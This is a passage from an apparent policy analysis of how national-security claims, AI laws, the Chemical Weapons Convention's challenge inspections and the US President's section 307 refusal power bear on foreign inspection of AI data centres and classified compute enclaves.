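Under the order, officials may also classify a collection of individually unclassified facts if together they reveal something new and damaging. A list of the chips, power supply and outages at every site that serves the military might qualify. But the collection must be government information, so a company's inventory of its own commercial chips does not become classified just because an intelligence agency would find it interesting.

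The government may also want to protect a site that contains no classified information. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 directs agencies to guard frontier models and the data centres that power them from foreign adversaries, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). Officials could cite that policy to refuse Chinese inspectors without claiming that the site holds classified information. Their case would then rest on the risk of theft or sabotage, which escorts and other forms of managed access can reduce.

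A second memorandum, NSPM-12, could make false claims about secret systems easier to detect. HSToday's *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security Systems* reports that the memorandum requires agencies to keep inventories of the national security systems they own or operate and update them yearly. If the government said that a data centre had run such a system for years, an earlier inventory should list it. But the inventories are for the government's own use, and foreign inspectors have no right to see them.

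### Data centres on military and federal land

A commercial data centre may also stand on land that the government owns. In July 2025 the Department of Energy selected four of its sites for AI data centres: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. That October the Air Force invited companies to propose data centres on about 3,100 acres at five bases, including Edwards in California and Robins in Georgia. Both announcements offered land, but no leases had yet been signed. Under the proposed arrangement, a private company would build and run the data centre, with the government as its landlord.

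A lease of this kind does not make the tenant's information secret. The company still owns its weights, chip records and customer data, even though the government owns the land. The armed forces generally grant such leases under 10 U.S.C. 2667, which requires that the land is not needed for public use for the time being. That requirement would make it awkward for the government to argue later that everything on the land was military.

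The lease does change who controls access to the data centre. Inspectors would have to pass a military gate, and on the way they might see aircraft, antennas or weapons stores, so the base commander would have a sound reason to restrict their route. A closed vehicle or a separate entrance could solve much of this problem, especially if the data centre stood at the edge of the base. Refusing the visit altogether would be harder to justify, unless secret work was also being done inside the data centre.

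Inspection can be more difficult on Energy Department land. Oak Ridge and Savannah River both do work for the nuclear weapons programme, and the Atomic Energy Act protects information about weapons design from the moment someone produces it, even if that person works for a private company. Inspectors would need to stay well away from that work, but a commercial data centre for AI training a few miles away would not contain nuclear secrets merely because it was also on department land.

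A developer could therefore have grounds to refuse inspection because of the land its facility is on, even if its contracts provide none. Meta has announced no classified deployment, but if it trained models on an Air Force base, the government could object to inspectors because of the site's location.

### A campus of 100,000 chips

As an illustration, suppose a company runs a campus with 100,000 accelerators, the specialised chips used for AI. The company has put 3,000 of them in a classified enclave with its own walls, guarded door and authorised network. The other 97,000 train and run commercial models.

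Without entering the enclave, inspectors could count all 97,000 commercial chips and check the register of their work. They could also measure the enclave from outside, put cameras at its doors to record equipment going in or out, and meter its electricity. If each chip, with its share of servers and cooling, draws 1.5 kilowatts, the enclave needs 4.5 megawatts and the whole campus needs 150 megawatts. A power line limited to 5 megawatts could supply at most about 3,300 such chips. Inspectors could therefore estimate the enclave's computing capacity without learning what it was used for.

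That limit can matter a lot. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40% of that in practice, the enclave's 3,000 chips perform 1.2 × 10^18 operations a second. An agreement might prohibit training runs above 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in a 2023 US order that Trump has since revoked. The enclave would need about 965 days to perform that many operations, while the 97,000 commercial chips would need about 30. Inspectors who could thoroughly check only the commercial halls would therefore cover by far the larger danger on this campus.

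Ten enclaves of the same size, working together without loss of speed, would reach the limit in about 96 days. With chips three times as fast, even the single enclave would reach it in less than eleven months. Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres for this reason. The calculation covers only the size of a training run. The company could move a finished commercial model into the enclave and improve it there with much less computation, and the change would go undetected under an agreement that limited what models can do.

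All of this depends on how well the company has separated the enclave from the rest of the campus. For example, if the enclave has no power line of its own, inspectors must estimate its electricity use by subtracting the commercial load from the campus total. The commercial chips draw 145.5 megawatts, so a 3% error in measuring their load is nearly as large as the enclave's entire demand. Even a perfect meter would reveal little about the work being done. Scher and Thiergart think it would probably be difficult to identify a chip's activity from its power use if a state were determined to hide it.

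A fast network connection matters more, because it could let the chips in the classified enclave join a commercial training run. Inspectors could check the cables that cross the enclave's boundary and limit their capacity without reading any of the traffic. Security officials also want few connections to a classified system, so they and the inspectors would largely agree on this. A high-capacity encrypted line to another secret site would be more worrying, since it could join several small enclaves into a large one.

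The same engineers may maintain both parts of the campus, and meters cannot record what they work on. Inspectors could interview them about the commercial halls, but an engineer who spent half the week in the enclave would not be allowed to describe that work, so the inspectors could not fully check her account of her time. She might also have to refuse to answer a question about the commercial model if it touched on the model's secret version.

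Shared storage could accidentally enlarge the enclave. If someone copied a secret file onto the commercial storage system, security staff would have to isolate the affected equipment until they had removed the file or destroyed the drives. During that time the government could truthfully tell inspectors that part of the commercial hall held classified information.

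## How today's AI laws treat national security work

Several laws already let outsiders examine the five developers' models or read reports about them. These laws are only a partial guide to an inspection agreement, because they mostly cover models and paperwork rather than buildings and chips, but their drafters had to decide how to treat military work. In general, a commercial model remains covered even if the armed forces also buy it, though the company or the government may withhold the military part.

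### The European Union's military exclusion

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers AI in the Union, including American ones. Article 2(3), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, excludes an AI system only "in so far" as someone sells, deploys or uses it exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Both ministries and private companies can rely on the exclusion.

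The word "exclusively" matters most because a system offered for both military and civilian purposes stays within the Act, as Recital 24, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, confirms. If OpenAI sold the same chatbot to a French bank and to the French defence ministry, the ministry could use it for military planning without following the Act, but OpenAI would still have to meet the Act's requirements for the product. Police who later adopt a system built for soldiers must make sure that it complies. A version sold only to armed forces and intelligence agencies would fall outside the Act.

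When a civilian system is also used for military purposes, the better reading of the Act is that only the military use is exempt. Developers have some room to argue that a single military customer exempts the whole product, because one sentence of the recital, read alone, places outside the Act a civilian system "used with or without modification" for military purposes. But the sentence before it protects only the freedom of military and security bodies to use such a system, and the binding article limits the exemption with the words "in so far".

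A developer would find it even harder to exclude a model from the Act. The Act treats a general-purpose model, such as the one beneath ChatGPT, separately from the systems companies build on it. Article 2(3) mentions only systems, whereas the Act's exclusions for research mention both systems and models. The developer could point out that Article 2(3) also preserves member states' powers over national security, but those powers belong to EU countries, and a Pentagon contract serves US security.

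The European Commission tells the public that the exemption covers systems "exclusively designed" for these purposes, but the Act's legal test is slightly different. The Act's wording is harder to abuse because outsiders can check who a company's customers are more easily than what its designers intended. The Act is less clear about the boundary between national security and public security, which includes policing. A contributor to Verfassungsblog expects that boundary to cause legal uncertainty.

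Inspectors who want to examine training would face a separate obstacle, because Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market. A model still in training therefore seems to be largely outside the Act, even if it will never have a military use.

### The Commission's power to evaluate models

Since 2 August 2026, the date given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*, the Commission's AI Office has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself. It may do so to check a company's compliance when the documents it has requested are not enough, or to investigate "systemic risks" from the most capable models, especially after a warning from the AI Act's scientific panel.

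The European Commission's *Article 92* sets out the procedure. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal tests and safeguards. If the Commission then asks for access, it must give its legal basis and reasons, set a deadline and state the possible fines for refusal. Under a separate article, these can reach 3% of the company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can appoint independent experts, who may examine the model through an API (the connection software developers use to send a model requests) or by other technical means, including its source code.

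Article 92 has no national security exception. The Commission is a foreign authority to an American developer, so its power under the article is the closest existing equivalent to a foreign inspection of a frontier model. But the article gives access to the model, not to the place where the company trained it. The Commission's experts could test whether a model helps with cyberattacks, but they could not use Article 92 to count the chips in a data centre or compare a register of computing jobs with the building's power use.

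A company with defence contracts could usually satisfy such a request without exposing secrets, because the weights of its commercial model are not normally classified and the military's prompts are on military networks. The US government could still obstruct it. In June it briefly barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, which would presumably have kept out the Commission's experts. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* gives a more ordinary reason for resistance: AI companies are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator.

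### The Council of Europe's looser wording

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024, and the United States signed it that month. Article 3 excludes matters of national defence from the convention. Governments also need not apply it to activities related to protecting their national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law, including human rights law.

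The convention's "related to" covers far more than the EU's "exclusively". A developer with both civilian and military customers cannot use the military ones to exclude its whole product from the EU's rules, but a government could argue under the convention that a commercial training run relates to national security because the armed forces will probably use the resulting model. That argument has little effect at present because the convention relies on governments' own reports and provides for no inspections, though the same phrase would matter much more in a treaty that allowed them.

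### Three American states

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three as a de facto national standard, since developers release the same models across the country.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from January 2028 |
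| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Required |
| National security redactions | Allowed in published documents | Allowed in published documents | Allowed in the audit report |
| How long the developer keeps the full text | Five years | Five years | As long as the model is deployed, plus five years |

California's law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a new model. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and report serious safety incidents. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), makes several allowances for national security.

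The definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", but not the models used for it. A developer therefore doesn't have to assess whether the US military might lawfully use its model in an attack that kills more than 50 people, though it must still assess whether the same model could help a terrorist make a biological weapon.

A developer may also black out parts of its published documents to protect national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full version for five years, so that someone could later check the explanation against it. However, the clause does not automatically give the state a right to see the full version. It also covers only documents that the developer publishes, not the risk summaries and incident reports it sends the state in confidence.

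The most unusual provision concerns federal contracts. SB 53 does not apply "to the extent that it strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. For example, a Pentagon contract might forbid a company to disclose how well its model carries out cyberattacks. If SB 53 required the company's risk summary to include that result, the company could omit it but would still have to provide the rest of the summary.

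A federal agency and a developer can therefore narrow a state law by agreement, perhaps in a document the public never sees. The word "strictly" limits this, since a contract that only makes disclosure awkward would not be enough. The clause's wording also requires a contract with the developer itself, so a company that supplied the military only through a contractor, as Anthropic did at first through Palantir, could not rely on that arrangement. Only California's attorney general can sue over a breach of the law, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company in the top group.

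New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The text published by the New York State Senate uses the same words as California's to exclude lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that developers must explain their national security redactions, as in California.

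Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) goes further by requiring an outside auditor to report on whether the company has substantially complied with the law, describe any significant failures and explain the methods used. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, notes that the company may redact the report for national security before publishing it. The company must also send the report to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency, but they too receive a redacted copy, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

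Illinois officials could therefore learn that a problem exists without learning what it is. If the auditor found that a company had skipped required tests on a model in a classified enclave, the company might black out that finding. The auditor would know whether the redaction was honest only if it had the clearances to enter the enclave. Developers have had little occasion to cite defence work against a compulsory audit, because these audits do not begin until 2028 and the Commission has had its power only since August.

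### Testing by the US government

The federal government relies on voluntary access. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to limited testing under President Biden. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate their models before release, as the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reported. Officials look for risks such as misuse and cyberattacks, but they cannot block a release.

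A month later the government added the National Security Agency's classified benchmark for cyber abilities. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the order that created the benchmark, lets developers give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Confidentiality and nondisclosure terms protect the company's information. Agencies may share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order has no provision for sharing them with other governments.

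The White House said in August that the framework was ready but did not publish it. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* says some secrecy may be unavoidable, because detailed tests of offensive hacking could help attackers improve their own systems. Five Democratic senators wrote to ask for a public framework and an unclassified reply within 30 days. They also asked whether independent experts would take part and how a developer could appeal.

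RUSI, a British defence think tank, contrasts the American arrangement with the European one. A published law sets out the European Commission's powers, so a company can read the grounds on which officials may ask for access. The American threshold is secret, so other countries cannot tell why one model crossed it and another did not.

Even the US government may not see the most capable models. *Under the Radar* (2026), by the conservative advocacy group America First Policy Institute, estimates that in early 2026 the models leading companies used only internally were about two months ahead of the public ones. It argues that the framework covers only models a company plans to release, although the order lets developers ask about models still under development. The institute wants companies to disclose their best models to the government at any stage, and one of its proposals would make this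 compulsory.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord created no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Basu summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

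Each company promised four layers of control. It will monitor its models' abilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended), and an internal team will check that the monitoring works. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" will make its own assessment, and a committee of independent directors will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes these commitments at length. They apply "during training and deployment", so on paper they cover the training runs that the EU's Act seems largely to miss.

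The four commitments do not mention military work. A company and its auditor would have to decide between themselves whether the audit included a classified enclave, and the government would have to approve the auditor's access. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. One company's auditor might therefore examine its work for the Pentagon while another's did not, and both companies could truthfully say they had passed an independent audit.

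### Why one government's tests do not reassure another

Suppose the United States and China agreed not to train models above a certain level of hacking ability, and the United States announced that the National Security Agency had tested a new American model and found it below the limit. Chinese officials would not know which tests the agency had used or what the model had scored. They would also have to trust an agency that might want to use the model, and a government reporting on its own compliance.

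If the President directed the agency to share its results, Chinese officials would still have to trust that it had tested the right model. The company could have submitted a weaker version and kept a stronger one for internal use. The America First Policy Institute fears a company could do this even to its own government. Inspectors also cannot tell from a list of tested models whether others exist. They need evidence about chips and how the company has used them, which a test of hacking ability does not provide.

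China could repeat some tests by paying for access to the commercial model, but it could not use that access to test a model still in training or one adapted for the military. The Commission's evaluations would not fill this gap either, because they cover models and not data centres, and China may doubt the independence of experts appointed by America's allies.

The existing arrangements could still help future inspectors. Audit reports and unredacted risk assessments would give them records made before any dispute began, which a company could not easily alter without contradicting its auditor's copies. An auditor approved by both governments could also check a secret document and confirm a few agreed facts without handing it over, but the White House accord gives foreign governments no part in choosing the auditor.

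## The US President's right to refuse chemical weapons inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, lets foreign inspectors into company buildings, which no current AI law does. Its members can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in one another's territory, and the treaty gives the host no right to refuse. The United States proposed such inspections in 1984, but in 1998 it passed a law that allows its President to refuse them.

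### The timetable of a challenge inspection

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, gives every member the right to request a challenge inspection of "any facility or location" in another member's territory, and the other member "shall permit" it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends the inspectors. Part X of the treaty's Verification Annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, sets out the procedure for the visit hour by hour. The annexes are as binding on members as the articles, as the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* confirms.

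A state that suspects a violation sends its request for an inspection to the OPCW's Director-General and to the Executive Council, a smaller body of member governments. The request must state which part of the treaty the other state is suspected of breaking and the information behind the suspicion. No citizen of either state may join the inspection team. The requesting state may send an observer, but only if the inspected state agrees. If an AI agreement had the same rule on inspectors' nationality, the United States would not have to admit Chinese inspectors to a data centre, even if China had requested the inspection.

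The Executive Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection. It can do so only if three-quarters of all its members agree that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope, and neither of the two states involved may take part in the decision. Members who abstain or stay away therefore help the inspection go ahead. If the Council had to approve each request instead, a great power could block an inspection with only enough allies to prevent a majority.

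The deadlines after that run from the inspectors' arrival at an airport or other point of entry.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before arrival | The OPCW tells the host which site the inspectors will visit |
| Within 12 hours after arrival | The host starts recording the vehicles that leave the site |
| Within 24 hours | The host accepts the boundary the accuser has drawn around the site, or proposes another |
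| Within 36 hours | The host brings the inspectors to the boundary |
| Within 108 hours | The host gives access inside the boundary |
| For 84 hours at most | The inspection lasts, unless the host agrees to extend it |

The 108 hours give the host time to dispute the boundary of the site. It may take 36 hours to bring the inspectors there and another 72 to negotiate. If there is still no agreement, the host's proposed boundary applies. The host gains little except time, because its boundary must enclose the whole area that the accuser asked to inspect. At most kinds of site that the host has already declared, the inspectors must reach the boundary within 24 hours and go in after a briefing of no more than three hours.

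With the minimum notice, the host of an undeclared site could have five days between learning the location and letting inspectors in. To make this delay less useful to a cheat, the treaty lets inspectors take air, soil and waste-water samples in a 50-metre band outside the boundary while they wait. They may also photograph departing traffic and check vehicles, but they may not check people on foot or private cars.

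These precautions would work less well at a data centre. Inspectors at the gate would notice lorries removing thousands of chips, but an operator could stop a forbidden training run and delete its records in minutes. An employee could also carry out a copy of the model's weights on a pocket-sized drive. A five-day wait would be tolerable only if the inspectors already had evidence the operator could not alter, such as readings from meters installed long before the request.

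### What the host may cover or switch off

Once inside, the inspectors do not have the run of the site. The host negotiates with them over each place they want to see, and the Chemical Weapons Convention gives examples of what it may do to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons:

- remove sensitive papers from offices
- cover displays, stores and equipment, including computers
- log off computer systems and turn off instruments that display data
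- limit the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals, or the substances they break down into, are present
- have the inspectors choose a certain number or percentage of buildings, or of rooms in a sensitive building, at random
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to part of the site

Some of these measures would suit an AI inspection. The limit on sampling lets inspectors check for a nerve agent without learning what the plant makes. Verification software could similarly protect a data centre's secrets by reporting only whether a computing job had exceeded an agreed size, if someone could build a version that both sides trusted.

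Random selection would also work, because a large training run occupies many halls at once. If a forbidden run used five of a site's 50 halls and the inspectors chose ten at random, they would have about a 69% chance of entering at least one of the five. They would then need a way to tell what the chips in that hall were doing.

The treaty lets a host log off its computers, which are usually incidental to the inspection of a chemical plant but would be the subject of a data centre inspection. A host that did the same under an AI agreement could admit inspectors to every hall and show them only logged-off machines. The agreement would therefore have to specify which systems stay on and which records stay readable.

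If the host gives less than full access, it must make "every reasonable effort" to answer the suspicion by other means. It must make the same effort to show that anything it has covered is unrelated to the suspected violation, for example by lifting part of a shroud or letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway. The inspectors' report must assess how much access and cooperation they received, and every member of the treaty gets a copy.

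The host may take measures "necessary to protect national security", but may not use that right to conceal a violation. The better reading is that the host may restrict what inspectors see but may not cancel the visit, even if it argues that keeping everyone out is necessary. The right applies "under managed access", and another paragraph requires the host to provide access within the boundary.

This still protects secrets well. A government could close the one room that mattered without breaking the treaty, as long as it made an honest effort to offer other evidence, even if the inspectors remained unconvinced.

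### How governments have restricted ordinary visits

No challenge inspection has taken place, so the only practical evidence comes from routine inspections. Amy Smithson's 1999 essay *Still Rudderless* describes the first two years of visits to American chemical weapons sites. The United States was destroying its stockpile and apparently had nothing to hide, yet inspectors consistently gave it the lowest of their three grades for cooperation. On one early visit, the inspectors had brought the wrong electrical adapter. Their American escorts would not lend them one or let them buy one at a nearby shop, because it would not have been approved equipment.

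In a more serious dispute, US officials cited health and safety when they refused to let inspectors weigh the large steel containers in which the Army stored liquid agent. Industrial firms often weigh containers of the same type. According to Smithson, US officials said privately that weighing would have shown the US declaration to be inaccurate, because workers had not filled all the containers to the same level and some of the contents had evaporated. The inspectors had to estimate the contents with ultrasound instead, which a cheat could defeat by replacing some of the agent with water.

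Smithson opposed the government's conduct and relied partly on anonymous interviews, so her account of its motives deserves some caution. A careless declaration also does not mean that a country is hiding weapons. But if she is right, officials gave a false reason to avoid embarrassment over some inaccurate figures. A company or government might similarly use a strategic designation to hide a badly kept register of chip use at a data centre where nobody had broken the agreement.

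Russia and South Korea repeated almost word for word the American reasons for restricting the tagging and sampling of munitions, and India objected to weighing equipment. US allies Germany, France and Japan also weakened inspections by pressing for a rule that inspectors hand over their notebooks for the host to copy, which could discourage inspectors from writing down their suspicions. The OPCW's own lawyers advised that the treaty protected the notebooks, but the Executive Council ignored this advice in January 1998.

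### From the 1984 proposal to the 1998 Act

In 1984 Vice President George Bush went to Geneva to present a draft treaty at the Conference on Disarmament, where governments were negotiating a ban on chemical weapons. The American draft called for inspections at any time and place, with no right of refusal. Smithson writes that this shocked other governments. At the time, states monitored arms agreements with satellites and spies, and Washington and Moscow did not begin routine inspections of each other's missile sites until 1988.

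Governments tested challenge inspections before they agreed to them. In June 1992, for example, Spain sent the Conference on Disarmament a report on a trial inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993, kept the duty to admit inspectors and balanced it with managed access.

American ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention was slow and partisan. President Clinton withdrew the treaty from the Senate in September 1996, after his election opponent, Bob Dole, warned senators against "illusory" arms deals. The Senate approved it the following April, five days before it took effect. Congress took another 18 months to pass the implementing law, which it attached to a large spending bill. The Senate passed that bill by 65 votes to 29 on 21 October 1998, and Clinton signed it the same day.

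The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 contained three provisions that Smithson considered damaging. Section 307 allowed the President to refuse inspections. Another section banned sending samples abroad for analysis, and a third reduced the number of chemical plants that had to report their activities.

Smithson blames neglect and political games between Congress and the White House, not the chemical industry, which had helped design the inspections and called their burden "reasonable and acceptable". The change may also have happened simply because in 1984 the United States mainly wanted to see inside Soviet facilities, whereas in 1998 Congress was deciding what foreigners could see in American ones.

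### One sentence with few conditions

Under section 307, now section 6727 in the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* title, the President may deny a request to inspect "any facility in the United States" after determining that the inspection "may pose a threat" to national security interests. The clause is self-judging, meaning that the President decides whether this condition is met.

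"Any facility" includes private factories as well as military bases, and the site need not hold classified information or do any military work. Smithson discusses the clause only in connection with challenge inspections, but its wording also covers routine ones. Under a similar clause for AI, the President could refuse inspection of a developer's whole campus, and nobody would have to show which part of it was used for a Pentagon contract. The contract would give him a convenient public explanation, though the law would not require one.

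The rest of the problem is what Congress left out:

- **Proof.** The President needs no particular evidence. It is enough that he determines that the inspection "may" pose a threat, and a small risk arguably satisfies that word.
- **Time.** The clause sets no deadline for the decision and no date on which a refusal expires.
- **Substitute access.** The treaty obliges a host that restricts access to offer other evidence, but section 307 does not require the President to offer any.
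- **Review.** It names no court, committee or outside expert to examine the decision.

The clause also does not require the President to publish reasons. The Act requires a yearly report to Congress on inspections "made" under the treaty, but those do not include inspections the President has refused.

The clause's only limit is that a refusal must be "consistent with the objective of eliminating chemical weapons", so a President who turned inspectors away from a secret nerve gas factory would exceed his power. But the President himself decides whether a refusal meets this condition, and without an inspection nobody else could easily prove him wrong.

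Congress wrote the neighbouring sections more carefully. One of them keeps inspectors away from a company's research, pricing and personnel data "unless required by the Convention", so the treaty takes priority if it conflicts with that section. Section 307 has no similar wording and refers only to the treaty's general objective.

Under the U.S. Code, the owner of a site may withhold consent to an inspection "for any reason or no reason". If the owner refuses a challenge inspection, the government must ask a judge for a criminal search warrant, with evidence showing probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law. The warrant must list the areas, documents and computers that the inspectors may examine, the samples they may take, and the times when the visit may begin and end. Anyone who wilfully obstructs an inspection authorised under the Act breaks the law.

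A company therefore cannot refuse an inspection on national security grounds. It can make the government get a warrant, and it can lobby the President, but only the President can refuse an inspection under section 307. OpenAI or Google would be in the same position under an AI law drafted this way.

### Arguments over whether the clause was needed

Some officials in the Clinton administration called section 307 boilerplate that would protect the country against frivolous requests. Others called it harmless because no President would ever use it. Smithson rejects both arguments. The treaty already lets the Executive Council stop a frivolous request and consider charging an abusive accuser for the inspection. Senator Pete Domenici, a Republican, objected that a power nobody intended to use "merely opens the door for other nations to follow our lead".

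Section 307 could also be defended on constitutional grounds, but it adds nothing to the protection that property owners already have. The Fourth Amendment protects people and companies from unreasonable searches, and a foreign inspection of private property is a kind of search. The treaty already allows for this by requiring a host to give as much access as its constitutional rules on property and searches permit, and the Act's warrant procedure puts those rules into effect. Section 307 also covers the government's own buildings, which the Fourth Amendment does not protect. If the President already has constitutional authority to guard military secrets, as a defender might reply, the clause was unnecessary in domestic law and only showed other countries that the United States might refuse inspections.

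The security defence of section 307 is better. A hostile state could request an inspection of a site so secret that inspectors would learn something even from a covered machine or an unusual room. The United States would have 12 hours to persuade three-quarters of the Executive Council to block the inspection, and might fail. It could withdraw from the treaty if its supreme interests were in danger, but the OPCW text of the treaty requires 90 days' notice, and the inspection would be over long before then. Section 307 lets the President protect the site immediately by refusing the inspection.

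That argument justifies an emergency power for a few exceptional places, but it does not explain why the power covers every facility in the country, or why the President can use it without offering the inspectors anything in exchange. A narrower clause could have required him to name the sensitive part of the site, open the rest, and propose another way to answer the accusation.

The United States could not have obtained this power openly under the treaty, which forbids reservations to its articles. A reservation is the usual way for a state to join a treaty while rejecting part of it, and the duty to permit challenge inspections is in one of those articles. Part X of the annex, which contains the timetable, is also excluded from the simplified procedure for changing technical details. Amending it would require a special conference at which no state voted against the change. Through section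 307, Congress gave the President this power in domestic law without the other members' agreement.

Smithson predicted that other governments would copy the American exemptions, some out of resentment and others to hide weapons. Two countries had already told José Bustani, then head of the OPCW, that they would adopt the American ban on sending samples abroad. The copying she documents involved samples, tags and scales. She names no state that had adopted its own version of section 307, so her fear that refusals would spread was still a prediction.

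### A power with no recorded use

No member had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, 28 years after the treaty took effect, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). No President could therefore have used section 307 to refuse one by then. Section 307 also covers routine inspections, but there appears to be no public record of a President using it to refuse one.

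Governments with suspicions have chosen less confrontational methods, and the OPCW has sent special missions to countries including Syria, Iraq, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. The British government showed the same preference in late November 2026, in the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*. It accused Russia of using riot control agents on the battlefield in Ukraine, called for the OPCW to identify those responsible, and asked Sudan to complete a national investigation.

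No President has faced the choice, so the lack of refusals is weak evidence that Presidents will restrain themselves. It is equally weak evidence that the clause has ruined the treaty. Rivals may have decided that a request was pointless because the President could refuse it, but they have not made requests to other countries either, and most of those have no known clause of this kind.

A challenge inspection might face practical problems even if no one refuses it. OPCW staff train for these inspections every year, but the organisation reported that by the end of May 2025, 51 of its 193 members had not designated a point of entry for inspectors, and 107 had provided no information on the radio frequencies that inspection teams could use. A few hours could matter more under an AI agreement, so governments would do well to settle visas, airports and approved equipment in advance.

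### Lawful at home and a breach abroad

A President who used section 307 to refuse a challenge inspection would probably be acting within US law. When a treaty and an act of Congress conflict, US courts generally apply the later of the two, and the Act is later. The United States would still have breached its obligation to the treaty's other members, and under the general law of treaties, a state's own legislation does not excuse a breach.

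The Executive Council could ask the United States to remedy the breach. If it did not, the treaty members' annual conference could restrict or suspend its rights under the treaty, but could not expel it. In a grave case, the members could refer the matter to the UN Security Council, where the United States has a veto. The suspicion that followed the breach might therefore harm the United States more than the legal consequences would.

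That suspicion is the main difference between section 307 and an exclusion written into a treaty. The other parties to an AI agreement would have accepted such an exclusion in advance, but not a power that Congress created alone. Whatever the President determined, they could treat a refusal under a similar American AI law as a violation, or as a sign that the data centre was hiding one.

China could pass the same law. Each government could then keep the other's inspectors away from any site it chose, while both still said the agreement required inspections and gave no right of refusal. Companies on each side would have little reason to believe that their foreign competitors were keeping to the limits.

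If Congress used the 1998 Act as a model for AI, it would also need to consider two other parts of the Act, the first of which concerns warrants. A judge can approve a challenge inspection of an unwilling company because making chemical weapons is a crime in the United States. If an AI agreement capped the size of training runs and Congress did not make it a crime to exceed the cap, officials would have no violation of domestic law to show the judge. A developer could then block the inspection by withholding consent, even if the President had not refused it.

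The other is section 102, which forbids the government to require anyone to give up a constitutional right for purposes related to the treaty as a condition of a federal contract. Without this rule, the Pentagon might be able to require every AI company it hired to accept inspections in advance, and a defence contract would then help inspectors get in. A company could still consent voluntarily under section 102, but the government could not demand it.

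When the United States joined the chemical treaty in April 1997, other members could not know that Congress would pass section 307 the following year. The treaty required each government to inform the OPCW of its implementing laws, but did not make membership depend on their contents. Negotiators of an AI agreement could ask to see each country's implementing law before the agreement took effect, and refuse to proceed if the law let a president or minister turn inspectors away when the agreement did not.

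## How nuclear safeguards separate military from civilian facilities

Nuclear agreements protect military secrets more openly than the American chemical weapons law does, because the agreements themselves specify which facilities or materials inspectors may not check. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carry out checks, known as safeguards, to detect any diversion of nuclear material from declared uses to weapons.

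The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) and does not oblige them to accept safeguards. All other members must accept safeguards on all nuclear material in peaceful use, but they may withdraw material for some military purposes, such as fuelling a submarine. The United States volunteered to accept safeguards outside its military programme. India, which never joined the treaty, negotiated its own division of its reactors into military and civilian.

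### The American list of eligible facilities

The American offer to accept inspections began as a concession to commercial rivals. In 1967 Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community complained that inspectors would disrupt their nuclear industries and learn trade secrets, while American companies escaped both problems. In December President Johnson replied that the United States would open all its nuclear activities to inspection except those with "direct national security significance", according to the U.S. State Department's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy*. Britain made a similar offer two days later, and a later version of its agreement kept exclusions "for national security reasons only" (UK government, 2018).

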